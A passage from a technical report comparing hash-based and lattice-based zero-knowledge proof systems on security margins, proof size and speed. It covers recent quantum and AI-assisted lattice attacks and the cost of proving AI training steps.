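The second deadline also requires a formal argument that the whole system is sound, because a zkVM joins many proofs into one. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) moved that deadline forward to early December. To measure progress, the Foundation built *soundcalc* (Ethereum), a calculator that estimates a system's security with and without conjectures. The tool's original description used ZisK, a zkVM, as an example of a system that relies on a heuristic, but a later version from Ethereum places ZisK in the proven Johnson regime.

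It isn't clear that any system met the targets. The readiness tracker in the Ethereum Foundation's *Scaling Ethereum Without Compromise* lists two zkVMs, OpenVM and RISC Zero, as still in testing. Both pass all 47 of the tracker's tests, but it doesn't give security levels or proof sizes.

The evidence on speed is much better. Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds. Kadianakis reports that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds in 2025, and that zkVMs could prove 99 percent of blocks in under 10 seconds on the target hardware. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenVM proved blocks from an Ethereum test network in six to seven seconds, using eight high-end graphics cards for each of two client programs.

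A large hash-based proof can meet a size limit if it is wrapped in a tiny elliptic-curve proof that the large one is valid. The Foundation's rules forbid wrappers with a trusted setup. An elliptic-curve wrapper also gives up protection against quantum computers, and it may not be safe even now. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) describes the Foundation's December 2026 warning that a cryptographic system behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash is vulnerable to today's computers. Tornado Cash uses Groth16, which is also a common choice for wrappers.

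Ordinary programming errors remain a risk too. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, August 2026) describes a tool that runs the same program on several zkVMs and checks for disagreements. It is mainly meant to find bugs that let a prover convince a verifier of something false or that make a valid program impossible to prove. Earlier that year, zkSecurity reviewed OpenVM's security in four phases (*Audit of OpenVM 2.0*, 2026).

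### Algebraic hash functions

Lattice advocates' second objection concerns the hash function. A long computation produces many proofs, and a zkVM merges them by proving that it has verified each one. Verifying a FRI proof with 256 queries and 45 hashes per query takes about 11,500 hashes, and the zkVM has to prove them all.

Standard hash functions such as SHA-256 shuffle and combine bits, which is awkward to express as arithmetic modulo a large prime. One hash can take tens of thousands of equations (Ivezic 2026, *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*). Poseidon, an algebraic hash function from 2019, consists mostly of additions and multiplications modulo a prime and often needs only hundreds. Checking the FRI proof would take 230 million equations at 20,000 per hash, compared with 3.5 million at 300 per hash.

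The drawback of algebraic hashes such as Poseidon is a simple structure that an attacker might exploit. One of Poseidon's designers notes in the slides for *Poseidon Initiative* (Khovratovich, 2026) that such functions date only from about 2016 and face different attacks from classical ones. Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm “Poseidon”* calls the function's security "currently unclear". a16z crypto says it has no confidence in algebraic hashes, although most hash-based systems in production use them.

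The Ethereum Foundation spent almost two years paying researchers to attack Poseidon. Ivezic reports that nobody published a practical break of a recommended version, but that estimates of how much computation an attack would need never settled. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said that the researchers had found problems in Poseidon2, a faster successor, that might require extra rounds of scrambling. In Anthropic's tests, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview improved on known attacks on Poseidon by less than a factor of ten. The model seriously weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, in the same research campaign, so this evidence hardly favours lattices over algebraic hashes.

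In August 2026 Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation announced that Ethereum would drop Poseidon from its plans anyway. Newer proof systems had made standard hashes practical to prove by working in binary fields, where XORing two bits is a single addition. Flock, a prototype from June 2026, proves 42,100 SHA-256 compressions per second on one laptop core. For Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 standard, it proves 30,700 runs of the scrambling step per second.

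In November, Ethereum Foundation researchers recommended Keccak-256 (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). They rejected the faster BLAKE3 because cryptographers have studied it less and it uses only seven rounds. The Foundation's planned proof system, leanVM, can prove more than 500,000 Keccak steps per second on the intended hardware. Buterin had estimated that a post-quantum Ethereum would need 200,000 hashes per second.

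This largely answers the objection for future systems, but existing zkVMs don't have to adopt the same approach. Flock's designers advise against using their prototype in production, and Ivezic gives 2027 as the target for a production version of leanVM. Binary fields are also subject to the Johnson-radius limit found by Alrabiah and colleagues, and their slow multiplications would hurt a proof of AI training.

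### The loss that grows with the computation

The remaining objection is about field size. A proven bound for FRI allows up to about n lucky values of r, where n is the size of the statement, so a cheater's chance of hitting one can be about n/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. More queries don't reduce this chance, because the cheater hits a lucky value during folding, before the verifier asks for any values.

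For a billion steps, n is about 2^30. Over a field of 2^128 elements, the chance is 2^30/2^128 = 2^−98, which limits the proof to 98 bits of security. Lattice Jolt loses only about five bits on a computation of this length.

A hash-based system can compensate with a larger field. The soundcalc page discusses moving RISC Zero from a field of about 2^124 elements, each a list of four 31-bit numbers, to one of about 2^192 elements, each a list of three 64-bit numbers. For a billion steps, the chance would fall from 2^−94 to 2^−162. Arithmetic with the random challenges would be slower, and folded values in the proof would grow by half, but the original data could stay in the small base field.

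Splitting the computation also helps. If a zkVM proves a billion steps in 256 segments, each segment has about four million steps, so it loses 22 bits of security instead of 30. Neither remedy needs a new assumption, so the objection is about efficiency. It still matters for the comparison with Lattice Jolt, because a hash-based system that looks fast over a 128-bit field may offer less security for the same long computation.

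### Current figures

The published speeds can't be ranked directly because Ethereum's tests measure seconds per block on several graphics cards, while Jolt's developers count processor cycles per second on a laptop. Proof sizes are easier to compare. By a16z crypto's figures, hash-based proofs are two to six times the size of lattice-based ones, or more. If a hash-based zkVM met the Foundation's final target, its proof could be about three times the size of Lattice Jolt's, but its security wouldn't depend on a lattice problem.

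| System | Proof size | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum zkVMs, December 2025 | – | 99% of blocks in under 10 s on target hardware | advertised 100 bits, possibly 80 |
| OpenVM, October 2026 | – | test-network blocks in 6–7 s on eight graphics cards | – |
| Post-quantum zkVMs other than Jolt (a16z crypto) | 200 to over 600 KB | – | often below 128 bits |
| Ethereum Foundation target, December 2026 | up to 300 KiB | – | 128 bits, provable |
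| Hash-based Jolt (Thaler's forecast) | several hundred KB | 5–10 million cycles/s on a laptop processor | – |
| Lattice Jolt | under 100 KB | over 2 million cycles/s on a laptop processor, over 10 million with its graphics chip | targets 128 bits, if Module-SIS is hard |

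## The quantum algorithm of November 2026 and the security margin of Module-SIS

Lattice Jolt's target of 128 bits is an estimate of how long the best known attack on Module-SIS would take. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for this family of problems that scales far better than any earlier attack, but it doesn't lower the estimate for any system in use. Whether an improved version could depends largely on the ring degree, module rank, modulus and norm bound, which designers already use to set parameters.

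### How designers estimate the cost of an attack

Attackers look for short vectors by lattice reduction, which starts from a basis of long vectors and subtracts them from one another until they are short. For example, the solutions of 12x + 45y = 0 modulo 97 have the basis (97, 0) and (69, 1). Three subtractions lead to the shortest solution:

```
(97, 0)  −      (69, 1)   =  (28, −1)
(69, 1)  −  2 · (28, −1)  =  (13, 3)
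(28, −1) −  2 · (13, 3)   =  (2, −7)
```

In thousands of dimensions there are too many combinations to try. The standard algorithm, BKZ (block Korkine–Zolotarev), works on a block of b basis vectors at a time. It finds the shortest vector within the block, adds it to the basis, and repeats with the next block. Larger blocks give shorter vectors, but the best known methods need about 2^(0.292b) operations per block on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.265b) on a quantum computer.

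A number δ slightly above 1, called the root Hermite factor, measures how good the result is. Blocks of 200 give a δ of about 1.0063, and blocks of 360 give 1.0043. For SIS with n equations modulo q, BKZ finds a solution of length about δ^m · q^(n/m), where m is the number of columns of A that the attacker uses. The attacker can ignore any column by setting the matching entry of the solution to zero. With the best choice of m, the length satisfies

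```
log2(length) ≈ 2 · √(n · log2 q · log2 δ)
```

The attack succeeds if this length is within the norm bound. A designer therefore sets the length in the formula equal to the norm bound, solves for δ and works out the block size the attack would need.

### An estimate for Greyhound

Greyhound's largest published setting, for 2^30 coefficients, uses a matrix with 18 rows of polynomials. At ring degree 64, that makes 1,152 ordinary equations modulo q, where q is near 2^32.

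The honest prover's answer z has about 6.5 million coefficients of typical size 1,350, so its norm is about 3.4 million, but the security proof has to allow much longer vectors. Subtracting two answers can double the length. To compare two extracted openings, the proof multiplies each by a difference of two challenges, which can make it 30 times longer if Greyhound's challenges obey LaBRADOR's limit of 15. Subtracting the results can double the length again. These steps give a factor of 120. Splitting z into two parts and the slack in LaBRADOR's norm proof contribute another factor of almost 3, which brings the norm bound to about 1.1 billion, or 2^30.1.

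With these numbers, the formula gives a δ of 1.0043, so the attacker needs a block size of about 360. Processing one block takes about 2^105 operations on an ordinary computer and 2^95 on a quantum computer. BKZ processes thousands of blocks, and each operation involves long vectors. The usual allowance for this adds about 30 bits, which brings the total to about 2^136 on an ordinary computer.

Designers of lattice proofs commonly treat a δ of 1.0044 as 128-bit security. By this estimate, a rank of 17 would give a δ of 1.0045, which is slightly too high, so 18 is the smallest rank that meets the target. Nguyen and Seiler also chose 18, which suggests the estimate is close to theirs.

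Doubling the norm bound would reduce security by about ten bits, while an extra row would add eight or nine. A mistake in tracking how much vectors grow can therefore remove much of the security margin even if no one finds a better algorithm.

An attacker would also need to find only one short nonzero x with Ax = 0 for each matrix A. Because s and s + x then have the same commitment for every s, an attacker could compute for years to find x and then use it against every proof that uses A. Since the setup is transparent, a regulator could prevent this reuse by requiring a fresh public seed for each audit.

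### How ML-DSA differs

ML-DSA, the NIST signature standard that Jolt's developers cite as a related scheme, also relies on Module-SIS. Its smallest version, ML-DSA-44, has a modulus near 2^23, ring degree 256 and rank 4. The degree and rank give 256 × 4 = 1,024 equations, close to Greyhound's 1,152.

The main difference is that Greyhound limits a vector's total length, whereas ML-DSA limits its largest coefficient, to about 4 percent of q. A forger's vector in ML-DSA has 2,304 coefficients, so its length could reach about 2q within that limit. A length limit of 2q would be useless, because the vector (q, 0, 0, …) is shorter and solves every equation modulo q. ML-DSA excludes that vector because its first coefficient is too large, and Greyhound excludes it because its length limit is about a quarter of q.

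ML-DSA's designers estimate that an attack on ML-DSA-44 needs a block size of 423. Processing a single block of that size would take 2^123 operations on an ordinary computer or 2^112 on a quantum computer. By the same measure, Greyhound is 17 or 18 bits weaker, and adding about two rows to its Module-SIS matrix would close the gap.

### What the algorithm solves

According to its title, the paper gives quantum algorithms for integral lattices and for low-rank module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Aaronson (2026) discussed the paper in *Now It Can Be Told* just before its release. A power-of-two cyclotomic ring is the ring of polynomials with X^d = −1, where d is a power of two. LaBRADOR and Greyhound use this kind of ring with d = 64. A module lattice of rank k is a lattice of k-dimensional vectors over such a ring, in which multiplying any vector by X gives another vector in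 the lattice.

Before publication, Anthropic showed its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the algorithm as an attack on certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, but doesn't name Module-SIS. a16z crypto considers Module-SIS a target too, according to EconoTimes' *a16z Urges Broader Post-Quantum Defenses After Anthropic Presents Algorithm* (2026).

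A quantum computer can use an LWE solver to solve SIS. It prepares the same kind of superposition of values As + e as in the attack by Debris-Alazard and colleagues, and uses the LWE solver to erase s. A quantum Fourier transform then turns the remaining state into a superposition of short solutions to SIS for the transpose of A, and measuring it gives one of them.

An LWE solver that tolerates larger errors e yields shorter SIS solutions. To yield a solution short enough to meet Greyhound's bound using about 2,450 columns, the solver would have to handle errors of typical size 30. An algorithm that solves Module-LWE only for smaller errors would return vectors too long to break the commitment. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, similarly warns that the modulus, the error size and the rank all strongly affect whether the attack works.

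### The running time

For ring degree d and rank k, CIRG gives the running time as

```
d^(poly(k) · log d)
```

ignoring factors polynomial in the input length. Here poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k. If the rank stays fixed, the time is d^(O(log d)), which cryptographers call quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of d but far more slowly than an exponential.

Ignoring the rank, d^(log d) equals 2 to the power (log2 d)², which is 2^64 for d = 256 and 2^81 for d = 512. Doubling the ring degree here raises the exponent only from 64 to 81, while for the best earlier attacks it roughly doubles the exponent. Relying on ever larger rings for security would therefore give much less protection from a quantum attacker than expected.

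At real sizes, the multiplier in the exponent largely determines how many operations the attack needs. CIRG used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate that number. Even with assumptions that favoured the attacker, it found that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. The older quantum attack on ML-DSA-44 takes 2^112 operations, so the new one needs more than 2^888 times as many.

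By a rough calculation, the new attack could become faster than the older one somewhere between ring degrees d = 4,096 and d = 8,192 at the earliest, where both would be far too slow to run. The new attack's exponent is above 1,000 at d = 256, where (log2 d)² is 64, so the multiplier on (log2 d)² is at least 15.6. The calculation keeps the rank at 4 and assumes that the older attack's exponent grows in proportion to d. At d = 4,096, the older attack then takes about 2^1800 operations and the new one at least 2^2250. At d = 8,192, the figures are about 2^3600 and at least 2^2640.

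### Small rings with a larger rank

LaBRADOR and Greyhound fix the ring degree d at 64 and get their security from the rank. ML-KEM and ML-DSA likewise keep d at 256 and raise the rank k for their stronger versions. The new speed-up applies when d grows, as CIRG points out. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update in which Aaronson stresses that the algorithm's cost is exponential in a polynomial of the rank.

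The unknown polynomial makes exact figures impossible, but two simple choices allow a comparison. The last two columns give the exponent of 2 if the polynomial were just k or k²:

| Commitment or standard | Ring degree d | Rank k | (log2 d)² | Exponent if poly(k) = k | Exponent if poly(k) = k² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 2 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 256 | 4 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
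| Greyhound, outer commitment | 64 | 7 | 36 | 252 | 1,764 |
| Greyhound, inner commitment | 64 | 18 | 36 | 648 | 11,664 |

The table is useful only for ranking the systems. CIRG's estimate shows that the real exponent for ML-KEM-512 is above 1,000, so the true polynomial must be larger than either choice. The comparison also leaves out the modulus and the norm bound.

Greyhound's inner commitment has a much larger security margin than ML-DSA-44 under both choices. Its outer commitment has a much lower rank because the committed digits are short, and its margin is about the same as ML-DSA-44's if the polynomial is linear. The lower rank is the main concern because an attacker who could open the outer commitment in two ways could swap the inner commitments, and with them the committed polynomial.

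An attacker cannot get around this by treating Greyhound's matrix as one over a larger ring. An attacker can always ignore structure, for example by treating a rank-4 problem with d = 256 as a rank-16 problem with d = 64, but the reverse would require the matrix to have a repeating pattern that a random matrix over the smaller ring doesn't have.

Greyhound's small ring degree protects it only as long as the attack's cost rises steeply with the rank k. If someone found a version whose cost hardly depended on k, d = 64 would leave an exponent of about 36, compared with 64 for the standards. An attack on Greyhound would then need a multiplier of at least 3.6 to take 2^128 operations, whereas 2 would be enough for ML-DSA. A better dependence on k would therefore matter more to proof systems than a further improvement in d. Aaronson similarly writes in his update that the practical effect on encryption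 may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the rank dependence.

More margin against the known attacks would require a relatively small increase in proof size. If Greyhound doubled every rank, a BKZ attack on the inner commitment would take more than 2^270 operations per block, up from 2^105. Each level of recursion would add perhaps 3.5 KB, mainly in outer commitments, and the proof would probably stay near 100 KB. Whether the higher rank would also resist an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm depends on how that version scales with k.

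### How experts and Anthropic responded

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it doesn't know whether the improvements will make practical systems any easier to break. It advises continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because delay would prolong the use of older systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break. It recommends that users of ML-KEM and ML-DSA choose the highest security level they can support. It also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly, and standardizing more alternatives even if they are less efficient. The planned hash-based version of Jolt fits this advice.

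On December 1, Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, predicted that it would take weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards. Two days later, NIST (2026) published a statement on what recent research implies for cryptographic security.

EconoTimes reports that Justin Thaler said the attack would take far longer on practical settings than older quantum attacks, so the security estimate for lattice-based Jolt hadn't changed. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Says Anthropic Result Does Not Change Current Security Estimates* (2026) attributes the same view to Andreessen Horowitz. Thaler leads Jolt's development and helped write the CIRG assessment, so his conclusion isn't independent support for that assessment.

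Thaler puts Jolt's quantum security in broadly the same category as ML-DSA's because both rely on the same problem, and says a serious attack on that problem could raise concerns about both. He adds that changing Jolt's parameters might restore some security. The comparison is fair for the hardness assumption but less so for the security margin, which depends on parameters that differ between the two. The public estimates of the resources the new attack would need are for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a proof system.

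Tsai quotes a Reuters report that the algorithm had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards, although the company agreed with outside cryptographers that the algorithm poses no practical threat.

Aaronson's first reaction, written before the paper came out, was stronger. He argued that structured lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers and that the field would have to fall back on unstructured ones. His later update on the rank weakens that conclusion for real systems, but it doesn't weaken his older complaint that NIST took an unnecessary risk to save space.

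Ryan advises organizations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce a mistake more dangerous than the attack. Developers of lattice proofs, however, can still change parameters easily because few people depend on these systems yet.

### Other attacks in 2026

The November result followed several other attempts to solve lattice problems. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, explains that HAWK relies on the module lattice isomorphism problem, in which an attacker sees a disguised version of a simple lattice and has to find the transformation that connects the two.

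Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice. An attacker can use it to recover a key for HAWK-256, the small version, in an estimated 2^38 steps instead of 2^64. The attack still takes exponential time, but HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore the original security. The attack relies on a feature specific to HAWK, so it doesn't apply to Module-SIS.

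The way Anthropic found the attack may matter more for proof systems than the attack itself. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the model needed only about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't a lattice specialist. Newer designs such as Akita have had much less scrutiny than HAWK, and both their developers and attackers could afford a similar search of their security arguments.

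Another claim, Daniel Simon's proposed polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, would have been far more damaging if correct. In this problem, the attacker receives many quantum states, each combining a random value x with x + s, and must find the hidden shift s. A sufficiently robust solution would solve important lattice problems.

*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved in August that Simon's algorithm can't work, even with a better analysis. Each state comes with a random label that the attacker needs to extract information about s, but the algorithm keeps only a few leading bits of sums computed from these labels.

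CIRG also mentions recent classical (non-quantum) attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. These attacks run in slightly subexponential time, meaning the exponent grows a little more slowly than the size of the problem. They are separate from Anthropic's algorithm, and Anthropic found no faster classical attack of its own on any mainstream lattice system.

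This kind of progress also extends to unstructured lattices. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a classical algorithm for unstructured LWE that takes 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) steps. It applies when the errors are very small or the modulus is unusually large. The speedup is tiny in practice, since ln ln n is about 1.9 at n = 1,000 and doesn't reach 3 until n is about half a billion. Hu notes that the analysis doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM, whose structure makes the equations depend on one another.

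### What a proof on plain SIS would cost

Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic released four papers in November, all with computer-checked proofs. According to CIRG, the papers include the attack as well as results that strengthen the theoretical foundation for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported that it found no better quantum attack on those lattices. CIRG sees these findings as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices can resist quantum computers.

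Avoiding the structure mainly makes encryption keys larger, which Aaronson has long argued users should accept. It would add much more overhead to a proof system. The commitments would not grow, though, because 18 polynomials of 64 coefficients take up as much space as 1,152 separate numbers.

The overhead comes from the challenges. Greyhound can use short polynomials as challenges because the entries of the matrix A are also polynomials, so multiplying by X before applying A gives the same result as multiplying afterwards. This doesn't hold for an unstructured matrix, so the challenges have to be small integers.

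If each challenge is 0 or 1, a cheater can guess it half the time, so reaching 128 bits takes 128 separate answers z instead of one. But the difference between two distinct challenges is always 1 or −1, which keeps the extractor's vectors much shorter. By the BKZ formula, about 580 equations would then be enough.

For 2^30 coefficients, the best arrangement would pass about 160 million numbers to the next stage, compared with 21 million in Greyhound. With around 500 equations and five digits per committed number, each further level of recursion would turn M numbers into about 1,600·√M, so recursion would stop shrinking the data at roughly 2.6 million numbers. At about a byte each, they would take up 2.6 MB, compared with 53 KB for Greyhound's proof, though a carefully designed last level might reduce the 2.6 MB somewhat.

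The prover would also have more to compute. Each committed digit would take part in about 580 multiplications, for a total of five trillion. In Greyhound, each digit takes part in only 18 multiplications for each of the small primes that its code uses, plus the work of the transforms. But the extra work would be plain matrix multiplication with small numbers, and a graphics chip built for AI training can do about 10^15 low-precision operations per second. The arithmetic alone could therefore take less than a second, and proof size would be the bigger obstacle.

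A designer could also remove only part of the structure by halving the ring degree to 32 and doubling the rank, which would keep the number of equations the same. Only about 2^74 polynomials of that length have coefficients between −2 and 2, so the prover would have to answer two challenges instead of one. The proof would be somewhat longer and an attacker would have less structure to exploit, but the scheme would still rely on Module-SIS.

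Removing all of the lattice structure would give up the main advantage of lattice proofs. A plain-SIS proof would be one to three megabytes, several times the 300 KiB that the Ethereum Foundation allows for hash-based proofs with provable security. A regulator who distrusts structured lattices would do better to ask for a hash-based proof, which is shorter and needs no lattice assumption.

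## Proving a training step with a lattice commitment: a worked estimate

A regulator can use a small lattice proof only if the developer has enough compute to produce it. For a training run, the compute needed depends mainly on how the developer turns a training step into equations, and less on the commitment scheme.

### What the proof of one step must cover

A training step takes a batch of examples and the current weights and produces new weights. In a single layer of a neural network, most of the work is three matrix products, followed by an update:

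```
Y   = X · W           forward pass
G_W = Xᵀ · G_Y        gradient for the weights
G_X = G_Y · Wᵀ        gradient passed back to the previous layer
W'  = W − η · G_W     update
```

X holds the layer's inputs, W its weights, G_Y the gradient that arrives from the next layer and η the learning rate.

The proof must tie the batch to the committed dataset, and W to the weights that the previous step produced. Without these links, a proof of correct arithmetic establishes little. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested the refactored public release of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's output. Changing the weights alone didn't make verification fail, because the code doesn't tie the weights to the claim.

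A claim about how much computing a training run used also needs a counter. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that each step's proof add the step's operation count to a public total and check that total against a limit declared in advance. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at about 10^25 operations.

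### Published proofs of training

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that proves whole gradient-descent steps. Each new proof also certifies the previous one, so the final proof covers the entire run and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps there were. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai et al., 2023) proves a step for a network of similar size in under a second. The two systems' proving times aren't directly comparable, because zkDL uses a graphics chip, doesn't chain its proofs and trains a different kind of network.

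For language models, the published systems prove only fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the main weights and trains two thin matrices beside them. For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, the thin matrices together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves such steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters, with one training example per step. The system is now called VeriLoRA.

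| System | Model | Proving time per step | Size | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes, later 15 | 1.4–1.6 MB for the whole run | aggregatable polynomial commitment |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | 9 KB per step | – |
| zkDL | 8 layers, 10 million | under 1 second | – | Hyrax (elliptic curve) |
| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion, LoRA | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | Hyrax (elliptic curve) |
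| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | size not reported, LoRA | 17–31 seconds | 4–6 MB for the whole run | – |

The ZKAudit figures and the later ones for Kaizen come from a comparison by Liang and colleagues.

When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 5,000 times as long as running it without a proof for a 64-token example, and 11,100 times as long for 2,048 tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the budget for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, at $100 million. At 11,100 times the cost of training, proving every step of such a run would cost about $1.1 trillion.

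Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, avoid proving every training step by showing that the finished model is close to an optimum. This method suits simple models with one best solution. A language model has a vast number of good solutions, so showing that it is close to one would reveal little about how the developer trained it.

### No lattice-based proof of training yet

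Nobody appears to have published a succinct proof that uses a lattice commitment to verify a training step or a language model's output. None of the six provers that Xia and colleagues measured uses a lattice commitment. They also found no hash-based prover that runs a large language model end to end, so post-quantum proofs at this scale are rare, whether they use lattices or hashes.

The closest lattice-based work proves much less than a training step. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning with Lattice-Based Hybrid Encryption for Quantum-Resilient Medical AI* (2026), participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates. Each proves that its update's norm is below a public limit, so a participant could pass by making up a small update without training. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) uses lattice commitments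 to check servers that jointly evaluate a linear model, but it doesn't produce a succinct proof.

One commercial system might be an exception. Attestable reports proving the output of Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company hasn't disclosed its proof system. It could be lattice-based, but outsiders cannot yet check its soundness.

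### The cost through a general zkVM

Lattice Jolt proves about 10 million processor cycles per second on a laptop with a graphics chip. If each of 10^25 operations took one cycle, the proof would take 10^18 seconds, or about 32 billion years. Finishing in one year would take about 32 billion laptops.

Even this is too optimistic, because the instruction set that a16z crypto lists for Jolt, RV64IMAC, has no floating-point instructions. A program has to emulate floating-point arithmetic with integer instructions, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate takes about 1,000 cycles for each pair of one multiplication and one addition. A run of 10^25 operations contains about 5 × 10^24 pairs, which raises the total to 5 × 10^20 seconds.

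Another gain of two to two and a half times, like the one Jolt made by switching to lattices, would make no practical difference here. The prover needs a method that doesn't add work for every multiplication.

### Proving a matrix product without repeating it

A dedicated proof for matrix products does this. Take a toy forward pass:

```
X = | 1  2 |     W = | 2  0 |     Y = | 4   6 |
    | 3  4 |         | 1  3 |         | 10 12 |
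```

The prover commits to all three matrices. The verifier then picks one random number for the rows, say 2, and one for the columns, say 3. In a multilinear polynomial, the two rows then have weights 1 − 2 = −1 and 2, and the two columns have weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3.

Combining the rows of X with these weights gives (5, 6), and combining the columns of W gives (−4, 7). Their dot product is −20 + 42 = 22. Applying both sets of weights to Y gives 8 − 18 − 40 + 72, which is also 22. If the prover had entered 13 in Y instead of 12, the second total would have been 28.

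This reduces a matrix product to one dot product. A sum-check then reduces the dot product to the value of each matrix's polynomial at one point, and the commitment scheme proves those values. Liao et al. and Sun et al. both prove matrix products this way.

Passing 4,096 tokens through one weight matrix is roughly a 4096 × 4096 × 4096 matrix product, which takes about 6.9 × 10^10 multiplications. The two input matrices and their product have only 5 × 10^7 entries in total. The prover still has to compute the product once, which an ordinary AI chip can do, but the work of proving grows with the number of entries, which is smaller than the number of multiplications by a factor of 1,365.

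Sun and colleagues also merge products from different layers and training steps. The prover has already committed to every intermediate value, so the proof doesn't need to follow the order of the computation. The prover can stack N products of the same shape and prove them together, so the proof grows with log N instead of N.

### What the commitment costs

Suppose the inputs and weights are signed 8-bit numbers. Each product is at most 2^14, and a sum of 4,096 products is at most 2^26. This is well below Greyhound's 32-bit modulus, so the sums don't wrap around. But an entry of Y can need 27 bits, while the entries of X and W need only eight.

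Greyhound uses base-16 digits, so an 8-bit number takes two digits and a 27-bit number takes seven. The three matrices therefore take about 1.8 × 10^8 digits. The inner commitment in Greyhound's largest setting has 18 rows, so each digit takes part in 18 multiplications for each small prime the code uses. Two 31-bit primes would be enough here.

The same count is possible for the other two foundations. The table gives the number of 32-bit multiplications needed to commit to one entry, leaving out the reductions modulo a prime:

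| Commitment | 8-bit entry | 27-bit entry | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve, 256-bit | about 640 | about 1,280 | – |
| Lattice, rank 18 | 72 | 252 | – |
| Hash-based, 31-bit field, rate 1/2 | about 27 | about 27 | hashing 8 bytes |

The elliptic-curve row assumes one or two point additions per entry and ten 256-bit multiplications per addition. Hashing eight bytes with SHA-256 takes a few hundred simple instructions. With those instructions and the reductions included, lattices and hashes need roughly the same amount of computation for 8-bit entries, and hashes need less for 27-bit entries. Lattices have a clear advantage only over elliptic curves, which is also the comparison that Jolt's developers measured.

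On an A100, a data-centre graphics chip from 2020, proving the matrix product would take about eight times as long as computing it, and nearly all of that time would go to the lattice commitment. The product needs at least 0.4 milliseconds in 16-bit arithmetic. Xia and colleagues measured about 10^13 integer instructions per second on the same chip. At five instructions per modular multiplication, the commitment would take about 3.4 milliseconds and the sum-check about 0.1.

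Larger matrices reduce this overhead, because the number of multiplications grows with the cube of the width, while the number of entries grows only with its square. At a width of 16,384, proving the product would take about twice as long as computing it.

These figures cover only matrix products and assume perfectly efficient code. In existing provers, the commitment accounts for a smaller and very uneven part of the time. The speed-up column shows the most that any new commitment scheme could gain by making those operations free:

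| Prover and workload | Time spent on the commitment scheme | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Expander, one transformer block | 1.6–5.5% | 1.06 |
| DeepProve, inference at 270 million parameters | about 23–34% | 1.5 |
| VeriLoRA, 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 26% (opening only) | 1.35 |
| VeriLoRA, 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | 47% (opening only) | 1.9 |
| ZKTorch, two-layer block | 56% (commitment only) | 2.3 |

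The shares come from Xia and colleagues. A lattice commitment could also speed up the rest of an elliptic-curve prover by allowing a smaller field, as it did in Jolt.

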